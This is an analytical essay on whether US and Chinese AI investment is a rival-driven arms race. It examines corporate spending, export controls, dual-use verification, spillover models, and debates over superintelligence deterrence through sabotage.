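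Competing companies also buy from each other, whereas a nuclear-armed state would be unlikely to lease missile silos from the enemy it wanted to deter. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering capacity it had arranged to use. Google uses its own AI chips and also sells systems built around them.

A government can raise taxes to pay for weapons that will never earn anything, but a company eventually has to satisfy its shareholders and lenders. Over the twelve months to September, the four American companies had a combined free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and capital spending) of $62 billion, down 70 per cent from a year earlier. In the latest quarter, free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta.

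### What happened when AI shares fell

The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 partly tested what AI spending depends on. If it depends on expected profit, companies should cut their plans when they expect to earn less. If it depends on a foreign rival, they should keep their plans despite bad financial news, and a government might help pay for them.

Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by almost 13 per cent on 29 October, the worst trading day in its history. Amazon's fell by about 7 per cent. Neither company reduced its spending plan for 2026. Microsoft, whose results had pleased investors, was the only one of the four to reduce its plan, and it did so because of the late deliveries.

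So the plans did not follow share prices, but they may still have followed expected profit. Managers also look at orders, and orders for cloud computing were growing fast. Chittum attributes part of Alphabet's fall to slower growth in its search business, which is no reason to build fewer data centres. But managers determined to outspend a competitor, American or Chinese, would have kept their plans too, so the October results fit both explanations.

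The companies' next spending plans, which they normally publish with their annual results, will be a better test. Alphabet and Amazon announced their October plans with the results that disappointed investors, before they knew how far their shares would fall.

Borrowing should tie spending more closely to expected profit, because a company that borrows has to keep persuading lenders, while one that spends its own cash can ignore sceptics for years. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) reports that rising costs were already pushing some of Microsoft's competitors towards the capital markets. A government guarantee would weaken the link between spending and expected profit, because lenders would no longer need to believe the profits would come.

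Neither Chittum nor Fitzgerald describes any government help for the companies. Leading members of Congress were giving up on the package that contained the Pentagon's AI infrastructure, and Rogers said that anything left of it would have to cover the shortfall that Venezuela and Iran had caused in the defence budget. The companies kept to their plans while the government's own AI spending was in doubt. This is only weak evidence that no government would step in, because the companies could still pay their bills.

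In China, 金融界 described 19 November as a "black Thursday" for Alibaba and Tencent shares. Neither company announced an immediate spending cut in response. Alibaba expects to spend most heavily in 2027 and the first half of 2028, and Tencent expects to stay near its current peak through 2027. Both then expect spending to fall as Chinese-made chips become plentiful, according to 中财网's *阿里、腾讯释放同一个信号* (2026). They linked this timetable to chip supply and cash flow. They plan to spend less from 2028 whatever American companies are spending by then, which does not look much like a race.

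### How governments shape private spending

A government can influence private investment without paying for it. Suppose it approves a power line to a data centre in one year instead of four. The approval costs almost nothing and appears in no AI budget, but it may bring forward billions of dollars of construction. If officials hurried because of a foreign rival, the timing of that investment is rival-directed. Officials might also leave companies unregulated for fear of falling behind. The share of private spending that depends on the rival, a, could therefore be much larger than one would estimate from public budgets.

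Subsidised loans work in a similar way, although they leave a record. Congress had already authorised lending of up to $200 billion, and the Department of War requested $20 billion to support it. The loans are for companies and projects that the department considers essential to national defence, including ones that would remove weak points in supply chains. They are not specifically for AI, and the $20 billion is part of the same doubtful package as the infrastructure money.

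Trade rules have a more visible effect. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, partly because it fears they would help modernise the Chinese armed forces, as Bego notes. In November Wu told Alibaba's investors that changing rules on computing power might force the company to lower its long-term investment plan. Alibaba now expects its cloud business to grow by 30 to 45 per cent next year, after 53 per cent in the latest quarter. According to *Alibaba Cloud* (Sean, 2026), the company may scale back its plan for 20 gigawatts of data centres until its own chips are ready. Tencent's managers expect the latest restrictions to speed up Chinese chip development, because all the effort will have to go into domestic chips.

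Government policy can therefore change how much companies invest and what they invest in, even when their customers are carmakers and banks. But Alibaba's case is very different from the usual picture of a race. A foreign government's restrictions may lead it to spend less overall, and it is replacing foreign chips to keep its business going, with no sign that it means to threaten anyone.

Bego argues more broadly that AI companies and armed forces are coming to depend on each other. The Pentagon signed contracts worth an estimated $53 billion with large technology companies between 2018 and 2022, and Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all made agreements with it in 2025. Google limited its part in Project Maven, a military AI programme, after employees protested in 2018, but several large technology companies now take part openly. The Chinese government, under its policy of "civil–military fusion",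 expects private companies to contribute to military modernisation.

These ties matter politically, but so far they account for little of the spending. The $53 billion is about $11 billion a year, or 1.5 per cent of what the four largest American investors plan to spend in 2026. A contract also doesn't guarantee that a company will do what the government wants. Anthropic clashed with the American government over the use of its models, and in March 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that could stop government contractors from working with it.

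The ties could matter more if commercial revenue disappoints. Bego cites a 2025 Deutsche Bank analysis suggesting that the main AI companies would need to make up a shortfall of about $800 billion by 2028 to recover their investments. Governments that regard AI as vital to security might then come under pressure to rescue the companies, and strategic rivalry could keep spending high after investors had lost faith. This prediction is still untested. Even a rescue would be hard to interpret, because AI investment contributed almost two percentage points to American economic growth in 2025 and a government might step in simply to avoid a recession. The rescue would count as rival-directed only if, without Chinese AI, the government would have let the companies fail.

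Governments can also use computing power that companies built for other purposes. Bego describes how the Chinese armed forces are experimenting with models from DeepSeek, a commercial developer, to make drones more autonomous. Data centres are just as adaptable, so even one built for banks may prompt a rival to respond.

Commercial data centres cannot meet every military need. The Pentagon's $46 billion request covers government-owned centres, including some abroad beside regional military commands, and computers in containers for units in the field. The Pentagon also wants to pay for some facilities that contractors would own and run, so it evidently expects to depend partly on private companies. A foreign general assessing American data centres would have to guess how much private capacity the armed forces could take over in a war, and how quickly.

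## Can anyone tell whom an AI capability is meant for?

A foreign general could learn a good deal about American data centres from outside. A large data centre needs land, power, cooling equipment and thousands of advanced chips, and satellite images, company accounts and trade records can reveal much of this. These sources don't show what the computers will be used for, or against whom.

AI is, for the most part, widely spread and hard to tie to a target. Critics of the nuclear comparison conclude that rivals will not react to it as they react to warheads. But a state may react to a capability precisely because it cannot tell whom the capability is for.

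### Why chips and models reveal so little

Daley points out in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that a single cluster of linked chips may serve research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. To find out which, a monitor would want to know how many chips the site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. Even this information might not be enough, because training a general-purpose model looks much the same whether the customers will be banks or an air force, and the developer may not yet know who they will be.

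The owner can also change the purpose quickly by running different software on the same chips. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect AI to cut the time needed to convert some civilian systems to military use from months to hours. Conversion may take longer than that, since an army would still have to secure the system and train people to use it, but a rival watching from outside would get little warning.

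A trained model reveals even less about whom it is meant for than the building that houses it. According to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*, outsiders can measure the footprint of computing but have nothing to weigh or count in software. A model may also have military uses that nobody planned. According to Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, developers try to make their models excel at mathematics, coding and science because broad ability brings in more revenue. A model sold for drug discovery may therefore also have some competence in the geometry of explosives.

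With open-weight models, the developer's purpose is almost completely separate from the user's. An ally, a rival and a criminal can all adapt the same published file and keep their copies, whatever the developer later decides. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) quotes two experts who see no nuclear equivalent to publicly releasing a capability that anyone can use and improve. A rival can test a published model to learn what it can do, but not how each user will use it. Users still need compute, so the capability spreads less evenly than the files do.

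A missile's range at least limits the countries it can threaten, but a model's owner can use it against a country at any distance.

### Attack or defence, military or civilian

In his 1978 work on the security dilemma, Jervis asked whether the arms a state buys to protect itself look different from those it would buy to attack. If they do, a peaceful state can protect itself without frightening its neighbours, and an aggressor gives warning when it starts to buy offensive arms. Fortifications are the clearest example of defensive arms, because they cannot cross a border. The distinction matters most when attacking is easier than defending, because if the weapons also look alike, even a peaceful state may buy offensive arms and be tempted to strike first.

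Jervis applied the same test to nuclear forces. A land-based missile can retaliate against cities or destroy the enemy's missiles in a first strike, so an opponent has to worry about every new one. Missiles on submarines cannot easily destroy other submarines, so two states that relied on them and wanted only to retaliate could ignore each other's new missiles.

Many AI systems are like land-based missiles in this respect. A model that finds flaws in software can help a defender repair them or an intruder exploit them. A rival can therefore infer little about a buyer's intentions from the purchase of such a model.

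States may not be able to reassure each other even when offensive and defensive arms are clearly different. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that when defence has the advantage, all states are inclined to buy defensive arms, so a state with benign motives has to make large concessions to prove them. Data centres pose a similar problem because peaceful and aggressive states both have a profit motive to build them, so building them doesn't show which kind of state the builder is.

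Jervis compared weapons with other weapons. In 2023 Vaynman and Volpe examined technologies that also have civilian uses. They considered how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones (distinguishability) and how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology (integration). Distinguishability determines how much an inspector would need to see, and integration determines how many other secrets the inspector would learn along the way. If a technology's military uses are hard to distinguish and it is deeply integrated, inspectors would have to see a great deal and would learn many other secrets in the process. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone" for arms control.

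They classified long-range missiles and the production of nuclear material themselves. Their definitions suggest the following places for warheads, compute and models.

| Technology | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | Integration | Prospects for verified limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warheads | Yes, once they find them | Low | Good |
| Enrichment plants | With difficulty | Low | Moderate, with intrusive inspections |
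| Compute | With difficulty | High | Poor, although large sites are visible |
| Trained models | Hardly at all | High | Very poor |

A data centre is easier to find than a warhead, but its purpose is harder to identify. Enrichment plants, which concentrate the uranium used in reactors and bombs, are the closest nuclear equivalent to data centres. Allison and Herzog explain that enrichment produces detectable emissions or needs large installations, whereas a state can assemble a weapon in a small laboratory. Monitors therefore watch the material. A government can still "hedge" by building its technical ability under a lawful civilian programme and putting off the decision to make a bomb.

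States have nonetheless let inspectors into civilian nuclear plants, because a visit reveals little about their armed forces. Daley thinks inspectors could learn a great deal from visiting a computing cluster, including how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, which sites support national security work and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable process.

Military and civilian versions of a technology can also become easier to tell apart. In the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union launched military missiles and space rockets from similar pads. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, largely because the Soviet Union rejected the inspections the Americans wanted. By the 1970s both countries had put missiles in underground silos to protect them from attack, while space rockets stayed above ground. Satellites could then tell them apart, and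 the two governments agreed to limit missiles without inspections.

The theory's predictions about the dead zone have mostly been right. Vaynman and Volpe put five technologies there: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since the 1950s and space technology since about 1970. Only biotechnology produced a lasting agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system. But they tested the theory only on weapons and the vehicles that carry them, and left out technologies such as electricity that merely improve other things. Applying the theory to AI therefore extends it beyond the cases that support it.

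The theory is also about agreements, so it predicts that states will struggle to verify limits on AI, not that they will compete over it. Still, a government that cannot check on its rival has more reason to prepare for the worst. Neither Jervis's question nor Vaynman and Volpe's is about who the target is. An inspector might establish that a cluster belongs to the Chinese army and still not know whether the army wanted it for a war with the United States, India or Taiwan.

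### The general-purpose argument

Many critics see a more basic problem with the nuclear comparison than verification. Michael Horowitz made an early version of their argument in *The Algorithms of August* (Foreign Policy, 2018). He argued that AI is general-purpose software, unlike nuclear weapons and battleships, which were hardware for fighting. He therefore expected many AI races among many countries and some violent groups, rather than a single contest between the United States and China. Private investors in North America put $15–23 billion into AI in 2016, more than ten times what the US government spent on its unclassified AI programmes.

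In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) base the current form of the argument on three differences between AI and nuclear technology. AI has far more uses, and none of its ingredients is as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium. Its strategic value also rises gradually with performance, whereas even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position.

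Chips come closest to being the missing ingredient. The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production of the most advanced ones, using machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. Horowitz and Kahn reply that smugglers have moved advanced chips to China on a large scale, that Chinese companies may eventually catch up, and that better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

These are good reasons to doubt that an agency modelled on nuclear inspectors could stop AI from spreading, which is the proposal Horowitz and Kahn set out to criticise. They are weaker evidence about whether states react to one another. A rival may well prompt a government to invest in a technology, even if the government cannot keep that technology from the rival. States can also race for something whose value grows gradually. Each extra warship adds only incrementally to a navy's strength, yet Chile and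 Argentina competed over tonnage. Horowitz and Kahn also allow for an exception, in which a breakthrough to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might give its creator a lasting advantage.

NIPP (2026) starts from the same premise and reaches a much more hawkish conclusion. It criticises both the American and the Chinese governments for treating AI as a class of weapons that negotiators could count and cap. It argues that because AI is a general-purpose capability, the two countries are competing over their industrial bases (compute, chip factories and skilled people). If so, AI's wide usefulness enlarges the contest, because anything that strengthens a rival's industry may matter.

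### From no visible target to no reaction

Whether an unlabelled capability provokes a reaction depends on how a possible target weighs the risk. Let p be the chance that the capability is military or will become so, q the chance that its owner would then use it against this particular state, L the harm that would follow, and c the cost of a response that would prevent the harm. A state that simply compares the two will respond if

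p × q × L > c

Uncertainty about which country a capability is aimed at can increase or reduce the number of countries that respond. Suppose, with invented numbers, that p is a half, L is 100 and c is 10. If everyone knows which country is the target, that country faces an expected loss of 50, which is more than c, so it responds and the others do not. If instead four countries each think they have a one-in-four chance of being the target, each faces an expected loss of 12.5, and all four respond. With ten equally likely targets, each country's expected loss is 5, which is less than c, so none of them responds.

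AI may make the wider reaction more likely than this sum suggests. A warhead used on one target can't be used on another, but the owner of a model can run copies of it against several countries at once, so the countries' chances of being a target need not add up to one. If each of the ten countries thought it had a 50% chance of being a target, each would face an expected loss of 25 and all would respond.

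Alarm should fade when the civilian explanation is convincing, conversion to military use is slow, the owner has no quarrel with the countries watching and a response would be expensive. Alarm should spread when conversion is fast, the owner has several enemies and each of them expects great harm. That expectation need not be realistic. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that fear of a disarming AI-enabled attack could provoke a preventive attack even if the feared one were not technically feasible. He adds that companies have strong incentives to exaggerate what AI will do because this attracts investment. Their advertising may thus increase the harm that foreign generals expect.

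A large computing programme with no clear target might prompt several rivals to respond at the same time, whereas a missile built for one neighbour might prompt that neighbour to respond. Each response to the programme might then worry other countries in turn.

The Space Shuttle was similarly ambiguous. The United States regarded it as a civilian vehicle, but Soviet officials feared that it could drop a nuclear weapon on Moscow, and in talks on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for a ban to include it. Because the Soviet Union was already America's main enemy, the case shows that ambiguity can worsen an existing rivalry but doesn't show that it can create one.

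The history of American export controls is a better test. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025) traces how the United States changed its treatment of Chinese buyers as it became more or less confident that it could tell civilian buyers from military ones. From 1996, American companies could sell a computer rated at up to 7,000 million theoretical operations a second to a Chinese civilian customer without a licence, but the limit for military customers was 2,000 million. The rule made sense only if officials could tell the customers apart. Under President Xi Jinping, civil–military fusion blurred the difference, and Washington increasingly stopped trying to distinguish them. In October 2022 it restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China as a whole.

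The Entity List shows the same change, in which doubt about some Chinese companies became a reason to suspect all of them. The list names foreign organisations to which American companies cannot freely sell controlled technology. It contained 1,065 Chinese entries in April 2025, nearly six times as many as in May 2019. About two-thirds of the additions were listed for supporting military uses in China.

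Relations between the two countries were also deteriorating over Taiwan and trade, so this case alone cannot show how much of the change came from ambiguity. Kot's other comparisons suggest that ambiguity matters mainly where hostility already exists. Taiwan's dominance in advanced chips has troubled Washington less than China's rise, although an army could use chips from either. In the 1980s the United States even sold China some military equipment because it wanted a counterweight to the Soviet Union, and it was not alarmed that the technology would strengthen the Chinese armed forces. In the 1990s, as American officials grew uneasy about China, European governments still saw it more as a market than as a threat.

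So a capability with no stated target is unlikely to alarm every country it could reach, but it will probably alarm those that already have reason to fear its owner, and there may be several. Many Western governments banned Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, from their networks, partly because they could not be confident that it was independent of the Chinese state. They did not reach this view separately, because foreign governments repeatedly cited a critical 2012 report by an American congressional committee.

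In Kot's account, Washington responded mainly by holding China back, not by matching a particular Chinese investment. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that governments may go further and restrict the movement of researchers, research and AI services as civilian advances become relevant to security. Anyone looking only for matching budgets would miss these reactions. A country with no chips to withhold would have to respond differently.

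### What governments can observe

A government can estimate p more precisely by looking at the computers' owners as well as the buildings. Kot's indicators for a company include its share of revenue from defence customers, its joint projects with military institutions, its executives' backgrounds and the state's power over its board. For a country, they include an official strategy such as civil–military fusion. The same indicators can make American companies look suspicious to Beijing. Kot cites scholars who find that public and private institutions are more closely connected in American defence innovation than in Chinese.

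Purchases of chips and electricity show how much computing a country could do. Daley thinks training is useful to monitor for now, because a large run needs so many chips and so much power that evidence should appear before the model is finished. Training will become less useful to monitor as developers improve models by giving them more computing time for each answer, which requires no new training run. Small sites spread across several countries would also be harder to count than one large cluster.

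Governments could make their military AI systems easier to recognise. Vaynman and Volpe propose that the leading states and companies form a "cartel" and require military AI to carry a verifiable digital mark or run on separate hardware. If rivals trusted the mark, they would have less reason to suspect unmarked systems. But the mark would only show which army uses a model, not which enemy the army intends to use it against.

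Military contracts, published doctrine and location give better clues to whom an AI capability is meant for. A contract to analyse images of a particular coast reveals more than one for office software. Doctrine may name an adversary, although governments can be as vague about AI as China is about its nuclear forces, which it says deter "other countries". The computing centres that the Pentagon wants to build beside its regional commands abroad would be more informative than most, because each command is responsible for a particular part of the world.

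## Does one country's gain in AI leave its rival worse off?

A Chinese warhead is of no use to Americans, but an AI model developed in China may cut an American company's costs, give American researchers a better method, or help to find a drug that American patients will take. Critics of the arms-race comparison therefore call AI positive-sum, meaning that countries' gains from it add up to more than their losses. A government may still have reason to react when a foreign country invests in AI, since governments may react to investments that benefit them and ignore ones that harm them.

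### What countries gain from each other's AI

"Positive-sum" means that gains exceed losses in total. If AI made one country richer by 20 and another poorer by 5, the sum would be 15, but the second country would still have lost. Optimists usually mean the stronger claim that nearly every country can gain.

*The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), an essay from the Bennett School, a public policy school at Cambridge, notes that about two-thirds of world trade in manufactured items consists of components and that no country makes everything AI needs. When American companies build data centres, for instance, TSMC sells more chips and ASML sells more chipmaking machines. The leading American and Chinese developers are competing for market share, which is close to zero-sum, and the essay attributes part of the arms-race talk to observers mistaking this for a contest between countries.

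Taiwan and the Netherlands are not America's rivals, however, and the United States limits which chips China can buy. A rival has to gain in other ways, such as using cheaper services, learning from published research or downloading open-weight models. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, had mixed effects on American companies. It cost much less to develop than comparable American models, and its developers credited much of the saving to better algorithms. American companies could study and copy what DeepSeek had published, but its success also shocked their investors.

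Trade can also make a country vulnerable. The Bennett School essay accuses the United States of using its control of important infrastructure to punish countries that do not comply. A country might therefore gain from foreign AI services and still want its own, in case the supplier cuts it off.

The essay does not estimate how much any country has gained from another's AI, and it concedes that AI has not yet been shown to produce growth. It appears in *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026), an anthology meant to challenge the zero-sum view. Its account of supply chains is convincing, but it does not show that the United States and China each gain on balance from the other's progress.

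### When a gain is not enough

Suppose sharing AI research would make country A richer by 10 and country B richer by 15. If A cares only about its own wealth, it should agree to share. But A may refuse because B would gain more and might spend its extra wealth on weapons. Scholars of international relations call this a concern with relative gains.

Let w be the weight A puts on B's gain. A values the agreement at 10 − 15w, and accepts it if w is less than two-thirds. The agreement is worth 7 to A if w is 0.2, and −2 if w is 0.8. The weight depends on who B is. The United States presumably puts little weight on British gains, because it does not expect to fight Britain. American sales of military equipment to China in the 1980s suggest that the weight can also change while the technology stays much the same.

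Countries find it harder to act on a concern with relative gains when there are many of them. If country A refuses country B's cheap AI services while a dozen others buy them, A may hold B back slightly but fall behind everyone else. This problem matters less to the United States and China, which mostly compare themselves with each other, than to a middle-sized country with several competitors.

### Why a benefit can still provoke a reaction

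A small model helps to separate whether A gains from B's investment and whether A reacts to it. Let xA be the amount that A invests in AI and xB the amount that B invests. A's payoff is

(10 + c·xB)·xA + k·xB − xA²/2

The first part is the return on A's own investment. Each unit earns 10, plus c for every unit B has invested. The second part, k·xB, is what A gains or loses from B's investment, however much A invests. The coefficient k is the spillover (the benefit A gets without paying for it) minus the loss from rivalry, such as lost sales or weaker security. The last part is the cost of A's investment, which rises faster and faster as land, power and engineers run short.

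A should keep investing until another unit costs as much as it returns. The next unit returns 10 + c·xB and costs xA, so A's best choice is

xA = 10 + c·xB

The reaction slope is c and does not include k, because A cannot change k·xB by investing more or less. The results below use invented numbers, with c set to 0.2.

| | B invests 10 | B invests 20 |
|---|---|---|
| A's best investment | 12 | 14 |
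| A's payoff if k = 1 | 82 | 118 |
| A's payoff if k = −3 | 42 | 38 |

When B doubles its investment, A gains 36 if k is 1 and loses 4 if k is −3. A invests two units more in both cases, so an outsider who saw only the spending could not tell whether B had helped or harmed A.

A can gain overall even if k is negative, because B's investment also makes A's own investment more productive. In this example, A gains whenever k is above −2.6.

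If c is zero, A invests 10 whatever B does. With k still at −3, this holds even if B doubles its investment and A's payoff falls from 20 to −10. India acted somewhat similarly when it decided not to answer Pakistan's short-range nuclear missiles with more warheads.

B's progress in AI may lead A to invest more, for friendly or hostile reasons. B's published research may make A's engineers more productive, or B's hacking tools may make it more urgent for A to invest in defence. A may also invest less because it benefits from B's work. For example, if A can download B's models for free, it may stop building its own. All of these responses are rival-directed by the counterfactual test, because A's investment depends on what B has done.

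The two effects are independent here only because of how the formula is written. In practice, a state with more to lose from a rival's AI often has more reason to build defences, so a very negative k may come with a large c. The example proves that "AI is positive-sum" and "states will not react" are different claims, but it doesn't show how often both are true.

### How economists separate help from harm

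A company's research can likewise both help and hurt its competitors. It may produce ideas they can use, or products that take their customers. If a study measured only the combined effect, the two might cancel out and the research would seem not to matter.

Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying technology spillovers and product market rivalry*, found a way to distinguish research that helps other companies from research that takes their business. They measured how close companies were in technology by the fields of their patents, and how close they were in the market by the industries in which they made their sales. If a company's value and productivity rise when companies with similar technology but unrelated products do more research, that is evidence of a spillover. If its value falls when companies with similar products but different technology do more research, they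 are probably taking its business.

To measure technological closeness, the economists compared the shares of each company's patents in several hundred fields. The score is 1 if the shares are identical and 0 if the companies have no field in common. A company with half its patents in chips and half in software would score about 0.71 against one that patented only chips. To get the pool of research a company might learn from, they multiplied every other company's stock of past research by its closeness to that company and added up the results. They repeated the calculation with sales in place of patents to get the pool of research that might hurt the company.

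A new technology might still raise research and productivity at many companies at once, even if none of them learned from the others. To account for this, the economists used changes in federal and state tax credits, which made research cheaper for some companies for reasons unrelated to their technical prospects.

An earlier study of 705 American companies found that spillovers outweighed the business that companies took from each other, and that research was worth at least twice as much to society as to the company that paid for it. In *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019) extended the data to 2015 and the sample to 1,985 companies. They estimated the return on additional research at 58 per cent for society and 14 per cent for the company. If rivalry had outweighed spillovers, companies might have been doing too much research, which the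 paper describes as an "arms race".

Lucking and his co-authors also found somewhat stronger evidence than the earlier study that companies do more research when their competitors do. So companies can react to each other's research while large spillovers also occur, in real data as well as in an invented formula. But the return to society is a total across many companies, so a particular company can still lose. The data also end well before the current AI boom, and they include only companies listed in the United States, so they do not measure what China gains from American research.

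A version for states would need to measure the same two kinds of closeness, in technology and in rivalry. Patents, research papers and published models could show whether two countries work on similar technology. Overlapping exports could show commercial rivalry, but measuring military rivalry would require other data, such as territorial disputes and past crises. Researchers would need pairs of countries that are close in only one of these ways, such as the United States and Britain, which have much technology in common but little hostility. The United States and China work on similar technology and are also rivals, so data on that pair alone could not show how much one country's gains help the other and how much they harm it.

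Researchers would also need a measure of how well each state is doing. A company's market value reflects what investors expect from its competitors, but a country's security has no market price. National income would capture the benefit of cheaper services but not a greater risk of losing a war. Researchers would also need a change in one country's AI investment that had nothing to do with the other country, such as a tax cut passed for domestic reasons. Because there are only a few large investors in AI, such cases will be scarce.

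### Could a lead be decisive?

So far k has been the same for every unit that B invests. Some people who expect much more powerful AI think that B's progress might help A for years and then suddenly become disastrous for A. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make this argument in "Superintelligence Strategy", claiming that a state with sole control of a superintelligence could overturn the balance of power.

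*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of that paper, bases its argument on an "intelligence recursion", in which AI carries out AI research without human help. The country that started one might turn a lead of a few months into an enormous advantage. It could then develop new weapons faster than anyone else, perhaps including missile defences good enough to make its rivals' nuclear weapons useless. Those rivals could not rely on its promise to use this power peacefully.

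Critics doubt several of these steps. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could thwart a disarming attack even by a superintelligence. It also cites others who expect spies to steal any advantage before it becomes lasting. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney point out that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that those months could matter if AI begins improving itself recursively. Whether they would matter depends on how fast AI could improve itself, and current differences between models are little evidence of that.

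Even a large lead in AI models would not by itself give a country a military advantage. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned that a Chinese lead could allow China to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) responds by asking which capability China would lead in, by how much and for how long. Drones require minerals, factories, trained units and supply lines as well as software, and the country with the best model may not have the most of these. Bauschard also sees a contradiction in fearing that advanced AI will escape human control while assuming that China's will obey Beijing. If neither country could control advanced AI, both would lose, regardless of which built it first.

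These are good reasons to doubt that the first country to build a superintelligence would dominate the others, but a government that believes its rival is about to gain a decisive lead may still act on that belief. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort if it thought American companies were close to human-level AI and wanted to act before their lead became permanent. Such a belief can make AI progress threatening even when the technology is making both countries richer.

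### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to respond to such a threat by sabotaging it. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after being attacked. Under MAIM, a state might not try to dominate through AI because it would expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeded, by cyberattack or, in the extreme, by bombing data centres.

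The threat is plausible because large AI projects are vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja note that data centres are too big and hot to hide easily underground, that security at most laboratories is lax, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips. They propose that states agree which activities would provoke sabotage, start with mild measures, and let each other verify what they are doing.

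A group at RAND, an American research institute, raised an objection that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its AI programme whether it stops to avoid sabotage or continues and is sabotaged, so it may decide that it might as well continue. Nuclear retaliation is different because an attacker would lose its cities as well as the war it had hoped to win.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful even if it doesn't stop the programme. It could steer a state away from the riskiest methods, such as a recursion, and force it to spend money on protection that it would otherwise have spent on research. A state that carried on regardless would also reveal its intentions, and its rivals could escalate. This is reasonable, but it concedes much of the objection. If losing the programme isn't enough of a penalty, deterrence has to depend on the fear of something worse, and that fear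 could also turn a dispute over data centres into a war.

Rivals also have to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes two possible mistakes. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a superintelligence project and attack. Or it might count the chips correctly but miss a better algorithm, as senior American officials apparently did before DeepSeek's R1. If each government feared an imminent attack by the other, both would have a reason to attack first.

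Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information is dangerous but say that any race to superintelligence carries this danger, with or without MAIM. They also note that in most projections, superintelligence arrives months or years after the start of a recursion, which would give rivals time to look more closely. But a government that has prepared to sabotage its rival can do more damage in response to a false alarm than one that has not. Their case is therefore much stronger for a version of MAIM with verification than for one that relies on spies.

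The critics disagree about what would work instead. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubts that sabotage has the features that made nuclear deterrence effective, including clear limits and the ability to identify an attacker. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, suggest making the United States more resilient so that a rival's breakthrough would be less dangerous. In the payoff example, resilience would reduce the loss from rivalry, whereas sabotage would reduce xB.

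A government that followed either course might respond to a rival's AI while barely changing its own spending on models and computing. It might instead hire more spies, protect its power grid or develop ways to disable chips.

### When a rival's progress makes both safer

A state can also react by rushing. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the technology-race model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, examines when states deploy a dangerous technology before they have learned to use it safely. Deploying early may bring victory over a rival, but it may also cause a disaster that harms both, so the two states share an interest in avoiding disaster even as they compete.

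Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration rather than taken from the model, that a disaster would do the state that is behind 100 units of harm and losing the race would do it L units. Cutting corners reduces the rival's chance of winning by 30 percentage points but creates a 20 per cent chance of disaster. This lowers the expected harm from losing by 0.3 × L and adds 20 units of expected harm from disaster, so the gamble is worthwhile if L is more than about 67. The state would take the risk if it regarded its rival's victory as a calamity, but would wait if it regarded it as a nuisance. If it were so far behind that cutting corners reduced the rival's chance by only 10 points, L would have to exceed 200, twice the harm of the disaster.

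In the model's main result, when the states are only moderately hostile or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state uses the risky technology only if it catches up. When the states are very hostile and the lagging state is fairly close to the leader, it is willing to risk using the technology while still behind, and catching up lowers the risk to both. The leader can then be safer after losing its lead, because its rival no longer needs to take that risk. Making the technology safer does not always help, since states may respond by deploying it sooner or in a more powerful form.

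The model concerns when states deploy a technology, so it gives no estimate of how much a rival's progress would increase their spending. It also assumes there is something to win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly increases the chance of winning. Believing that a lead would be decisive may therefore be harmful even if it is true.

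Rivals can sometimes do better by sharing. In *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), the leading state gives the other some of its discoveries in return for a promise not to pursue one dangerous technology. Each state keeps the bargain because it expects to do worse without it. But if the rewards for coming first are high, the bargain works only when the gap between them is within certain limits.

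### What a rival gains from a warhead

Warheads offer a rival few of the side benefits that AI does. A rival has no everyday use for another country's warheads, as it does for AI it can rent for office work, and governments keep warhead designs secret. If the payoff example were about warheads, most of the spillover would disappear and the loss from rivalry would remain.

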